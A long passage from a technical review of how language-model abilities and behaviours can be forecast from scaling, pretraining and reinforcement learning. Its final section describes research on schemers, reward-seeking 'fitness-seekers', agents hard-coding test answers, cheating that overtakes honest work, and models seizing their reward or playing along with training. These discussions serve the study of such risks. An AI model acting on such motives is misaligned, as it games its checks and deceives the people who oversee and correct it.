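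The researchers tested the approach on tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. They fitted it to the 47 models with no more training compute than the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, then predicted the scores of the other 30. For the arithmetic tasks, they lowered the cutoff to a quarter of that compute because too many of the weaker models already had nearly perfect scores. The forecasts were much more accurate than ones based on compute. With so many models, several apparent jumps turned out to be steep but smooth curves.

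They also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and in September tested them on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The predictions held up on the emergent tasks. This is much stronger evidence than a test on a held-out set chosen afterwards, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit models that did not yet exist.

The same method predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, using weaker models and their scores on simple benchmarks. It gave programming ability a large weight in both agent tests. But only GPT-4 and Claude 2 were held out in one test, and only GPT-4 in the other.

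The forecaster has to estimate β on the target task, and the successful forecasts used some models that scored slightly above chance. Pooling makes it more likely that such a model exists, but it doesn't solve the problem of abilities that no model has. Forecasting a new model's performance also requires its benchmark scores or the compute efficiency of its family.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead examines what a given pretraining budget can achieve once developers have applied their best post-training. The researchers collected scores for about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026 and, for each level of compute, estimated the score that only 2 per cent of models exceed. This score also follows an S-shaped curve as compute increases. At $10^{24}$ FLOPs, it is 83 per cent on a test of following instructions and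 54 per cent on hard mathematics problems.

They fitted the boundary to one period and checked it on the next. On four of six tests it held steady, with the share of newer models above it within 2 points of the intended 2 per cent. In mathematics it kept rising. Most periods lasted three months, and the team compared models only within the same range of compute, so this check shows stability over a short time and provides little evidence about larger models. Using compute to predict the boundary helped less than one might expect, reducing the average error in coverage from 3.6 points with a flat line to 2.2 with the curve.

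Pretrained models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following. In those two areas, a forecast from pretraining alone would have understated what developers could get out of the same model.

### Whether equal loss means equal ability

The two-step method would be safer if models with the same loss always had the same abilities. Lourie and colleagues build on the results of *LLMs on the Line* to argue that they do when the pretraining data are the same. When they compared pre-norm and post-norm models, both designs fell on the same curve of accuracy against loss. They used easy tests because the models were small and would only have guessed on harder ones.

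If the claim is right, a researcher can choose between two designs without predicting any ability. The design that needs less compute to reach every loss would also need less compute to reach every ability. This method doesn't work for choosing between datasets.

Patel and colleagues found only a weak relation between loss and test performance among models that differ in pretraining data and post-training. They ranked 18 reasoning models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, by their loss on web text and compared this with their ranking on six hard tests. The average rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The result doesn't contradict the narrower claim about models trained on the same data, but it rules out using loss on general text to compare models from different developers, which is the comparison people most often want to make.

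Their alternative is to have each model read an expert's solution and to record the model's predictions at every token. A model that can't solve a problem may still give the right next step a high probability. They computed 80 measures from these predictions, such as how often the expert's token was among the model's five most likely, and used some of the tests to learn how to combine them. On the remaining tests, the rank correlation was 0.81.

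These measures, which the team call proxy metrics, also helped to predict the later part of a training run. The team used checkpoints up to step 80,000 of a 7-billion-parameter model to forecast its scores on ten tests at step 1.4 million. The typical error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 using the loss and 5.5 using compute. However, the proxies gave the most accurate forecasts on only five of the ten tests, and no single measure worked in every case. The team also haven't shown that the curves extend from one model size to another.

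Hu and colleagues drop the fixed formula and train a small neural network, NeuNeu, to forecast accuracy. It receives a model's scores from the first fifth of a training run, along with the probability the model gives to each of 256,000 tokens of text. They suggest that averaging these probabilities into one loss discards useful information, since two models can have the same average while doing well on different tokens. They trained NeuNeu on 144 runs of models with 90 million to a billion parameters. On 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves, even though the team gave those curves the true later loss.

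The results only partly support the idea about averaging. A version of the network given the average probability did worse than the full one, as expected. But a version given no information about the loss beat the averaging version on eight of the ten standard benchmarks the paper lists. Much of NeuNeu's advantage therefore seems to come from using the trend in accuracy early in the run. That helps developers decide whether to continue a run, but before training starts, they have no early scores to supply.

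### Training on the test task

Scores can also rise because developers train on material that resembles the test. This differs from contamination, where the test questions themselves end up in the training data. Adding thousands of exam questions to the pretraining text is legitimate, but the model may then pass an exam benchmark at a pretraining loss where older models scored no better than chance. A graph that includes both old and new models would seem to show an ability appearing with scale, or a sudden improvement in efficiency, when the main change was in the data.

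The title of a 2024 paper by Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt states its claim: "Training on the test task confounds evaluation and emergence". Zhang and colleagues cite it as evidence that benchmark scores of pretrained models have become inflated over time. Snell and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism in controlled finetuning experiments, where a few hundred task examples were enough to move the threshold without any change in the pretrained model. If pretraining included such examples for some models in a series but not others, their thresholds will differ by an amount that a forecaster can't determine from the loss.

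Training on test-like material is a particular risk for methods that pool many model families, because newer models tend to be both larger and more heavily trained on such material. It also makes the rising boundary in mathematics harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues found no clear sign that contamination had inflated frontier models' scores on the 2025 AIME, but ordinary training on similar problems remains a possible cause of the rise. Finetuning every model on the same task data before comparing them would remove some of the difference in exposure. However, the comparison would then measure how well the models learn the task, which may not be the ability the forecaster set out to predict.

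## Predicting what reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model

Developers train models with reinforcement learning (RL) as well as finetuning them on examples. They use RL especially in mathematics and programming, where a program can score each solution 1 or 0. Researchers disagree about whether RL can create new abilities or only makes a model use existing ones more reliably. If RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, a forecaster could in principle find every ability the model will show after RL by testing the pretrained model thoroughly enough.

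### Why failed attempts teach nothing

Most experiments in this dispute use an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). For each problem, it samples a group of solutions, often eight, and compares the reward $r_i$ of each with those of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The advantage $A_i$ sets how strongly training pushes the probability of solution i up or down. If one solution in eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.6 and each of the others gets about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the model. This is true even if one of the solutions has only a single slip in its last line, because it gets the same reward as nonsense. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Composition-RL* that a problem the model solves every time is just as uninformative.

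Rewards can therefore start to work only if the model sometimes succeeds by chance. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model has a probability p = 0.001 of solving a problem on each attempt, 64 samples have about a 6 per cent chance of including a success, and a group of eight has a 0.8 per cent chance. GRPO would therefore get a training signal from that problem about once in 125 visits. Researchers average pass@k over all the problems in a test, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

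### Base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to look for abilities that RL had added. If RL makes new problems solvable, the trained model should stay ahead of its base model, the one it started from, however many attempts both get. The team compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

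The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems on 5 per cent of attempts. RL raises the rate to 60 per cent on 80 of the problems but lowers it to zero on the other 20:

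| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 48% |
| 8 | 34% | 80% |
| 32 | 81% | 80% |
| 128 | over 99% | 80% |

Yue's team saw the same trade-off within a training run. Accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256 fell.

With hundreds of attempts, a model may reach the right answer by luck. The team therefore read the solutions to the hardest school-level word problems, where fewer than 5 per cent of attempts had succeeded. The base model had reached the right answer to 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one sound solution. The curves also crossed in programming, where a solution must pass a set of tests and a model can hardly succeed by guessing.

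The team also measured the probability the base model assigned to solutions written by the RL-trained model. These solutions were about as probable as the base model's own likelier ones, which suggests that RL had not introduced a new way of reasoning, though the check covered only two problems. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, had a pass@k well above its base model's at every k tested. Forecasters should therefore expect training on a stronger model's solutions to add more than the base model's own pass@k would suggest.

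Yue and colleagues treat the base model's pass@256 as an upper bound on the accuracy that RL can reach. This bound is a loose forecast, since all six RL algorithms they compared ended more than 40 points below it.

The ceiling may not hold in general either. In a blog post about their own experiments, Yuan and colleagues object that it applies only to tasks where the base model already has a decent pass@k. If the base model can solve nearly every problem given enough attempts, few problems are left on which RL could show a new ability. Yue's team leave open whether much longer training would change the result. *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) claims in its title that prolonged RL "expands reasoning boundaries".

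### Rewards for combining skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether rewards can teach a model to combine skills, as imitating examples did in the SKILL-MIX experiments. They invented functions that transform strings of characters, so that pretraining could not already have covered the task. A model first learned to predict the output of single functions, such as f and g, through ordinary next-token training. The team then trained it with RL on problems that required applying one function to another's output.

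The model learned to solve combinations of functions it had not seen, including combinations of more than two. The ability also carried over to a different task if the model had already learned that task's basic skills. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

The model's gains depended heavily on which tasks earned rewards. When Yuan's team rewarded only single functions, the model became very good at those but still failed to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar result in mathematics. After RL on two separate skills, models often solved over 69 per cent of problems that needed just one of them, but almost always failed when a solution needed both. *OMEGA*'s RL training left out problems that combine skills, which Yuan's team had found necessary, so its result is consistent with Yuan's claim.

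He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared the two kinds of reward directly in models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Their tasks involved operations on lists and other data structures. In a single-step problem, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero. A combined problem might add two more steps, deleting the first item and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. RL on single steps often improved single-step scores but did little for combined problems. RL on combined problems improved scores on those problems and mostly preserved or improved single-step scores. A pilot test in which a model had to call several software tools showed the same asymmetry.

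They explain the asymmetry with a bound on the failure rate for tasks of T steps:

$$P(\text{failure}) \le C_T\,\varepsilon$$

Here ε is the error rate on single steps, and $C_T$ grows when situations that are common in long tasks are rare in single-step training. If the model sometimes completes all T steps without a mistake, $C_T$ is at least T. With an error rate of 1 per cent and 20 steps, the bound is therefore at least 20 per cent. If one kind of situation also makes up 10 per cent of the steps in long tasks but 1 per cent of the single-step training, $C_T$ is at least 200, and the bound guarantees nothing. The bound was derived to explain results the team already had. It is a worst-case limit, so it indicates when a forecast from single-step scores is unsafe but does not predict the actual failure rate.

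Ordinary problems can still give a model some practice in combining skills, since many have several steps. Xu's team made harder problems by chaining two math problems, so that a number in the second depended on the answer to the first. Other researchers had used RL to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ordinary problems, and it scored 6.6 points higher on the chained problems than the model it started from.

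Training on chained problems also improved scores on ordinary tests. Compared with ordinary RL on the same amount of data, it raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 28.1 to 30.3 per cent and that of a 30-billion-parameter model from 29.2 to 40.7 per cent. The second gain may be partly due to a weak baseline, because after ordinary RL the 30-billion-parameter model scored well below a 14-billion-parameter one.

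### When rewards cannot start the process

Two later studies included combined problems in RL and still found no gain unless the model had seen some combinations earlier. Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, begin with a theoretical argument. RL often includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the base model's probabilities. If the base model solves a problem with probability Q, the best balance between reward and penalty gives a success rate of

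$$\frac{Qa}{(1-Q)+Qa}, \qquad a = e^{1/\beta}$$

This multiplies the odds of success by a, which is about 148 if β is 0.2. A success rate of 10 per cent then rises to 94 per cent, and a rate of 0.1 per cent rises to 13 per cent. A rate of one in a million rises only to about 0.015 per cent, and a rate of zero stays at zero. The gain in percentage points is largest for problems that the base model solves about 8 per cent of the time.

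The formula is less restrictive than it looks. A language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so Q is never zero. Developers can also weaken the penalty or drop it, as Yue's team did in their training runs, and then the limit is how often the model samples a success. The formula also treats each problem separately, so it leaves out the possibility that rewards on easy problems make a model better at hard ones it has never solved. Yuan's team observed this with longer chains of functions.

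To test the argument, Ni and colleagues trained transformers with about 45 million parameters from scratch. One operation replaced each character of a string according to a fixed table, and another moved the first character to the end. Models trained only on two replacements or two moves in a row scored zero on problems that mixed the operations, and GRPO on mixed problems did not help. When mixed problems made up 2.5 per cent of the pretraining data, accuracy on them reached 75 per cent and GRPO added at most about 10 points, so most of the ability came from pretraining. That 2.5 per cent was still a large number of examples, nearly 1.7 million of the 67 million training samples.

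In another of Ni's experiments, models pretrained only on problems with two or three steps scored zero on one-step problems, yet GRPO on one-step problems raised the score by about 6 points. A model that scores zero on a test can still succeed often enough for RL to improve it, because the test can miss rare successes.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) finetuned the pretrained model Qwen2.5-1.5B on arithmetic problems with disguised numbers, then applied RL. To test whether the model could combine calculations, they used problems that chained several short ones and required the model to carry each result forward. RL on chains of three to five calculations produced large gains when the finetuning examples included chains of two, but no improvement when they included only separate calculations, even though the model could do those. Krishnamurthy and colleagues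 acknowledge that this is in tension with Yuan's result.

Their main experiment involved a choice between strategies. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The finetuning examples worked forwards from the start, backwards from the end, or used either method at random. All three versions of the model scored about 80 per cent on problems with two to five steps. These are their scores on longer problems, with six to nine steps:

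| Methods in the examples | Before RL | After RL on short problems | After RL on long problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

A forecaster who compared the models before RL, on either short or long problems, would not have predicted which one would perform best after RL. The model with both methods performed best because RL quickly taught it which method suited which kind of problem. It then became more accurate at using them, but only when the RL problems were harder than the finetuning examples.

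The forwards-only model also shows how pass@k can mislead. When it had to find the starting number in long problems, it scored 10.7 per cent before RL and 11.0 per cent afterwards. There were only 11 possible answers, so random guessing would score about 9 per cent, and 64 random guesses would include the right one more than 99 per cent of the time. Pass@64 would therefore suggest that the model could solve almost all these problems. RL rewarded the lucky answers, but they didn't come from a sound method that RL could strengthen.

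### Complete solutions and separate skills

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that these studies disagree because their models started in different states. It proposes two measurements to take before RL. Full-solution support is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts, estimated with pass@k. Primitive coverage is how reliably the model carries out each required skill when told which operation to perform and given the input. Since one weak skill can spoil the whole solution, a problem's coverage score is that of its least reliable skill.

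The two measurements define three regimes, each with its own forecast:

| Regime | Complete solutions | Separate skills | What to expect from RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Common enough to sample | Reliable | Pass@1 rises a lot, pass@k at large k changes little |
| Composition-limited | Rare or absent | Reliable | If some solutions earn a reward, both rise; otherwise nothing happens |
| Acquisition-limited | Rare or absent | Missing or unreliable | Little gain until other training supplies the skills |

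If a model solves whole problems but seems to lack the skills the researcher assumed they require, the measurement is probably at fault. The model may be using a shortcut or a method the researcher didn't expect.

On this account, RL mostly amplified abilities that Yue's models already had, while Yuan's, Ni's and Krishnamurthy's models had to learn combinations. The difference between Yuan's success and the two failures would be whether the model ever produced a complete solution by chance. Yuan's team used only the model's own outputs for RL, so some of those must have been correct before the model could learn anything about combining functions from the rewards.

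Qu tested the framework on strings of five digits. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any tens. Applied to 52714, F gives 27145, and G then gives 57145. Each test problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. Qu gave three small models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, different supervised training, then the same RL. In the table, the first number in each cell is pass@64 before RL and the second is pass@1 after it:

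| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 3% → 17% | 9% → 40% | 2% → 23% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 18% → 45% | 7% → 31% | 63% → 98% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 89% → 99% | 53% → 87% | 99% → 99% |

After training on F and G separately, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly but solved none of the combined problems. RL did not help the two Qwen models. With 100 combined examples, complete solutions began to appear, and RL then raised accuracy well above what 64 attempts had achieved before. So pass@64 was not an upper limit on what RL could achieve here, though the original models might have matched that accuracy with far more attempts.

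Gemma is the exception, since it went from no observed successes to 48 per cent. Qu later checked the training records and found that, before RL began, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 RL training problems (0.3 per cent) at least once in 64 attempts. If the 150 test problems were equally hard, Gemma had about a 64 per cent chance of solving none of them. The forecast of no gain failed because the test was too small to detect the successes that RL could use. It would have needed about 1,000 problems for a 95 per cent chance of detecting at least one success.

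The evidence for the second measurement is weaker. Models trained on F and then on 300 combined examples scored at or near zero when asked to perform G by itself, yet they used G correctly in some complete solutions, and RL improved them. The framework would have classed them as lacking G, which they evidently had. One result with Gemma hints that the measurement is useful. Gemma had no observed complete solutions after training on F alone or on F and G separately, but RL improved it only after training on both. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not show primitive coverage adds any predictive power beyond full-solution support. There is also no principled way yet to set the thresholds between regimes.

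### Coverage, loss and information

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to measure complete solutions. Qu describes coverage as the probability that a pretrained model assigns to high-quality responses, and says it affects what later training and search can recover in ways that the loss alone does not capture.

Two models can have the same loss but different coverage. Suppose every problem has exactly one correct solution. One model gives each solution a probability of 1 per cent, which is a surprise of 4.6 nats. A second model gives half the solutions a probability of 50 per cent and the other half 0.02 per cent, and its average surprise is also 4.6 nats. With 256 attempts per problem, the first model would solve about 92 per cent of the problems and the second only 52 per cent. The second model is more accurate before RL, but on half of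 the problems it would rarely produce a correct solution for RL to reward.

Qu cites a 2025 study by Kang and colleagues in which models with higher scores after supervised finetuning sometimes performed worse after RL than models with lower scores. Pass@k at large k and the loss on held-out examples predicted the final results much better than those scores did.

*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) distinguishes abilities that training elicits, because the model already has the relevant knowledge, from abilities that training has to teach. It compares the two using excess description length, the number of bits of generally useful information that a model absorbs during finetuning. Across several model families, sizes and kinds of task, the paper reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and that in many cases a few bits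 from a single example unlock much of a model's best performance.

Krishnamurthy's experiment suggests why so little information can be enough. A model that has mastered both methods only needs to learn which one suits each of two kinds of problem. There are four possible assignments, so specifying the right one takes two bits. A reward of 1 or 0 provides at most one bit per attempt, and only about 0.01 bits on average if one attempt in a thousand succeeds. By this reasoning, rewards are a practical way to select a method the model already has but a very slow way to supply knowledge it lacks.

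The measure gives forecasters an easy check on whether a model already has an ability, although it comes from finetuning on examples and so does not directly predict the outcome of RL. If performance jumps after finetuning on a handful of examples, the model probably had the ability already and failed earlier mainly because of the prompt.

### What to measure before training

A forecaster should sample from the starting model on the problems planned for RL, with the same prompts and sampling settings. The useful figure is the success rate on each problem, because averages hide which problems can produce a signal. If GRPO samples G solutions, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

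$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

With eight samples, the chance that a group will affect the model is 0.8 per cent for a problem the model solves once in a thousand attempts, 34 per cent for one it solves 5 per cent of the time, and over 99 per cent for one it solves half the time. Averaging over the problems gives the share of groups that will affect the model at the start of training. Estimating how many of the successful solutions were lucky guesses also requires reading some of them.

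If the model produces no complete solution, the next step is to find out what is missing. Qu suggests giving the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it finishes the rest. If the model fails even on separate skills, it probably needs more training on them. If it has the skills but cannot start or link the steps, it may need a few hundred examples that combine them, as in Qu's experiment, after which the forecaster should measure again. The forecast also depends on which problems RL will use, since RL on separate skills gives little reason to expect gains on tasks that combine them.

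These figures go out of date as the model improves. In one of Xu's runs, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 12,000 problems. The share it solved on every attempt rose from near zero to over half within 50 steps, then levelled off at about 75 per cent. That left only around 3,000 problems that still produced a training signal, so a forecast based on the first steps would have overestimated the later gains.

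The forecast should cover both pass@1 and pass@k, with k fixed before training. A rise in pass@1 alone would fit the view that RL amplifies abilities the pretrained model already had, while a rise in both would count against it, at least up to k attempts. Qu's protocol requires researchers to take the measurements and assign the regimes before seeing any RL results, but the experiments so far cover only toy problems and models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

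## Predicting dispositions from rewards and narrow training data

A model's success rates before RL help predict what it will be able to do afterwards, but they are less useful for predicting its dispositions, meaning what it tends to do when it could do otherwise. For example, a coding agent may be able either to fix a bug or to make the tests pass without fixing it, and if the reward depends only on the tests, both count as success. What the agent does on an unfamiliar task depends on the pattern of reasoning that training has strengthened. Researchers have tried to predict that pattern from the rewards and from the model's tendencies before RL.

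### Selection among motives

*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, restates the behavioural selection model that Redwood published in 2025. The model is a causal graph in which a pattern of reasoning produces actions, the actions earn reward, the reward determines how much influence the pattern has on the deployed AI, and that influence has further consequences in the world. A motive can aim at any point along this chain.

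Three families of motive would gain about as much influence as possible. A fitness-seeker aims at influence itself or a close cause of it, such as reward. A schemer aims at a consequence of having influence, such as a long-term goal, and pursues reward only as a means. A kludge is a patchwork of narrower motives that together produce the best-rewarded behaviour. Since all three produce almost the same behaviour in training, reward can't select among them, and the outcome depends on what Redwood Research calls implicit priors, which include how likely each pattern was before RL.

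Suppose that a coding agent's reward is the share of tests its code passes plus a score between 0 and 1 from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Suppose also that training penalises departures from the starting model with strength β, as in Ni's formula. The share of attempts that follow a pattern is then proportional to its share before RL multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$, where R is the total reward. With invented figures:

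| Pattern of reasoning | Share before RL | Tests passed | Reward-model score | Share after RL, β = 0.05 | Share after RL, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do what the user wants | 90% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 60% | 0.4% |
| Hard-code the test answers | 8.9% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| Work out what earns reward | 1% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 36% | 91% |
| Do so to serve a long-term goal | 0.1% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 4% | 9% |

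Hard-coding disappears because the reward model gives it a low score. With the stronger penalty, most attempts still follow the user's wishes after RL, but with the weaker one almost none do. The bottom two patterns earn the same reward, so the ratio between them stays at ten to one. A forecast would need the starting shares to predict that ratio, as well as the rewards to predict the rise of reward-seeking. In a real model, the starting shares are hard to measure because a motive may not appear in the text.

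The wording of the training prompt can also change the forecast. In inoculation prompting, the prompt openly permits an exploit, so a model that uses the exploit is still following instructions. If doing what the user wants earns the same 1.9 reward as the other two, it still accounts for about 99 per cent of attempts at either value of β. Redwood Research likewise expects the technique to help well-intentioned motives earn close to the maximum reward. When developers also score the model's written reasoning, a 2026 framework predicts whether the reasoning will stay readable, based on whether its reward conflicts with the reward for the final answer.

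Redwood Research argues that training may favour a single goal that applies everywhere over a kludge of separate habits, because it reinforces the goal in more situations. This advantage exists only if the goal makes good behaviour easier to learn than separate habits would. Redwood Research also argues that a schemer must take an extra reasoning step to conclude that reward matters only because it serves the long-term goal. Nothing in training requires this step, so it might weaken or never form. Redwood Research doesn't support either argument with measurements, and considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise at all.

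Some fitness-seekers would be hard to tell apart even in principle. RL reinforces each action according to its return, the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones usually discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

A model might be motivated by the reward for a whole episode or by the return on its current action. Developers often give language models a single reward at the end of an episode. Every action then has the same return as the episode, so both motives lead to the same behaviour in training. Behaviour could differ in deployment, where a model motivated only by the return on its current action has less reason to cooperate on a long plan.

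*Fitness-Seekers* also predicts that a model that cares only about reward in the current episode should be noticeable in safety testing at first, for example because it would seize control of its reward if developers honestly offered it the chance. If developers then train against such warning signs, they may select for a model that gives up reward now to keep its influence. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, a LessWrong post, concludes that RL favours models that seek reward within the current episode, while habits from before RL may favour those that look beyond it. The author thinks the first outcome is most likely, but gives moderate odds to a model that looks further ahead and plays along with training to protect its goals. Nobody has checked these judgements against trained systems.

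### Motives that earn the same reward

In the coding example, two equally rewarded motives keep their original ratio. That result depends on the penalty for leaving the starting model. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) works out what happens without one. The model chooses among a few actions, and the probability $\pi_i$ of action i is proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$. Training on the average reward changes each parameter at the rate

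$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for the action and $\bar r$ is the current average. Two actions with the same reward have the same advantage over the average, but the more common one gets a larger update because the model samples it more often. If one starts at 10 per cent and the other at 1 per cent, the first parameter initially rises ten times as fast. The ratio between them therefore grows throughout training, and the more common action eventually dominates.

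The same rewards and starting shares lead to different forecasts under different training rules. Chance also affects the outcome, because real training estimates each update from a small batch of attempts. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that started with two equally likely actions ended with very different shares, depending on which action the first few batches happened to contain. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced the differences between runs.

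An early lead for one action can also delay a switch to another that earns more. Suppose that honest work solves 80 per cent of tasks, cheating always earns the full reward, and failure earns nothing. If a model starts with 30 per cent honest attempts, 5 per cent cheating and 65 per cent failures, the average reward is 0.29. The parameter for honest work rises at a rate of 0.153 and the one for cheating at only 0.036, so the model learns honest work first. Once it works honestly 95 per cent of the time and cheats the other 5 per cent, the average reward is 0.81. Honest work earns only 0.80, slightly below that average, while cheating still earns 1, so cheating starts to gain. In this toy model, a good starting point only delays the switch, so a forecast has to include the length of training.

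Geodesic also applies the equations to motives that behave alike on the training tasks but differently elsewhere. Whichever motive starts with the larger share comes to dominate, but the training curves are identical in every case, so a developer would have to test the model outside its training tasks to learn which motive dominates. Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) demonstrated similar dynamics in language models, but they had instilled the competing motives by finetuning the models on a mixture of transcripts. Geodesic cautions that its toy models do not prove that the effects occur in ordinary language models.

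### How reward-seeking could take over

Geodesic's equations cover a single task. The blog post *Physics of RL* (2026) asks what happens when a model trains on many at once. It sorts every attempt into one that reasons about how to get reward and one that doesn't. The average reward in one environment, meaning one kind of training task, is

$$R = p\,s + (1-p)\,l$$

Here p is the probability of reward-seeking reasoning, s is the average reward when the model reasons that way, and l is the average reward when it doesn't. The post calls l the local skill, because it consists of habits that work in one environment. Each of the three quantities is a logistic function of an underlying number: z for p, x for s and y for l. If training follows the slope of the reward, these numbers change at the rates

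$$\dot z = \alpha_z\,p(1-p)(s-l), \qquad \dot x = \alpha_x\,p\,s(1-s), \qquad \dot y = \alpha_y\,(1-p)\,l(1-l)$$

The constants $\alpha_z$, $\alpha_x$ and $\alpha_y$ are learnabilities. Reward-seeking becomes more common as long as it earns more reward than the local habits. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it, and either one can in principle reach a perfect score. Reward-seeking starts out rare, so the local skill gets nearly all the practice. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts with an advantage and the local skill is slow to catch up. It can also win without an initial advantage if its own skill improves fast enough.

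With many environments, progress in one can carry over to the others. Suppose that the habit of reasoning about reward transfers fully between N environments and local skills don't transfer at all. Then z changes N times as fast, while y changes at the same rate as before. As an illustration, let s stay fixed at 0.8, let l start at 0.2, and let the other two learnabilities be equal. For reward-seeking to reach half of all attempts before the local skill catches up, the equations require:

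| Reward-seeking before RL | Environments needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 26 |
| 0.1% | 257 |
| 0.01% | about 2,560 |

If reward-seeking is ten times rarer at the start, it needs about ten times as many environments. *Physics of RL* calculates a similar relation, which is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. In its simulations of up to 10,000 environments that differ in difficulty and similarity, more diverse training still favours reward-seeking, as long as reward-seeking has an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills. The number of environments in those simulations means little, because the paper rescales the distances between environments to keep the results in a convenient range.

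Much of the argument depends on that proviso. A model that learns to debug one program gets better at debugging others, and if such skills transfer better than reasoning about reward does, training in more environments can favor the local skills. One commenter adds that arithmetic is useful almost everywhere without being reward-seeking, so broad usefulness alone doesn't distinguish reward-seeking from local skills. Another suspects that narrower motives might draw a model's attention to the best strategies more readily than general thoughts about reward would.

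A further objection is that the model leaves out the difficulty of learning a skill. If one general skill replaces hundreds of local ones, it might win no matter how rare it was at first. But if reward-seeking still relies on the local skills, it is one more thing to learn and brings little benefit. In the equations, reward-seeking and the local skills are unrelated, which the author concedes is probably unrealistic. If reward-seeking could build on local skills, as the author also suggests, it would win more easily, so whether the model's estimate of its chances is too high or too low depends on what else the model leaves out.

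Commenters also question the definition, because a model could plan ahead without treating the scoring process as something to manipulate, or the reverse. For example, a fitness app's model whose reward counts steps might plan carefully to force its user to exercise without tampering with the reward signal. The author replies that the aim was to separate actions that happen to earn reward from reasoning about how the grading works. Such reasoning need not lead to bad behaviour, so a correct forecast of reward-seeking would not show whether the model is dangerous.

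All of this is untested. The author reports that reward-seeking reasoning has arisen in real RL without anyone aiming for it, but that observation came before the equations and doesn't show that they describe what happened. The post proposes experiments on small language models but reports no results. Researchers would use finetuning to set the advantage of reward-seeking and its starting probability, then run RL on one environment at a time, measure how far each skill transfers, and check whether larger sets of environments let rarer reward-seeking take over. The last check could refute the central forecast.

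### Rewards that inherit preferences

In these toy models, the reward is fixed in advance. Rewards from a reward model also depend on pretraining, because developers usually make a reward model by finetuning a language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading open reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to each of 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

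The Llama-based models ranked words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about communion, such as "love" and "friends", lower. On average, the ten top-scoring words for a Gemma-based model included five about communion and none about agency, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for a Llama-based model. The difference also appeared in the probabilities that a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and a 3-billion-parameter Llama assigned to these words, even in the versions that had only been pretrained.

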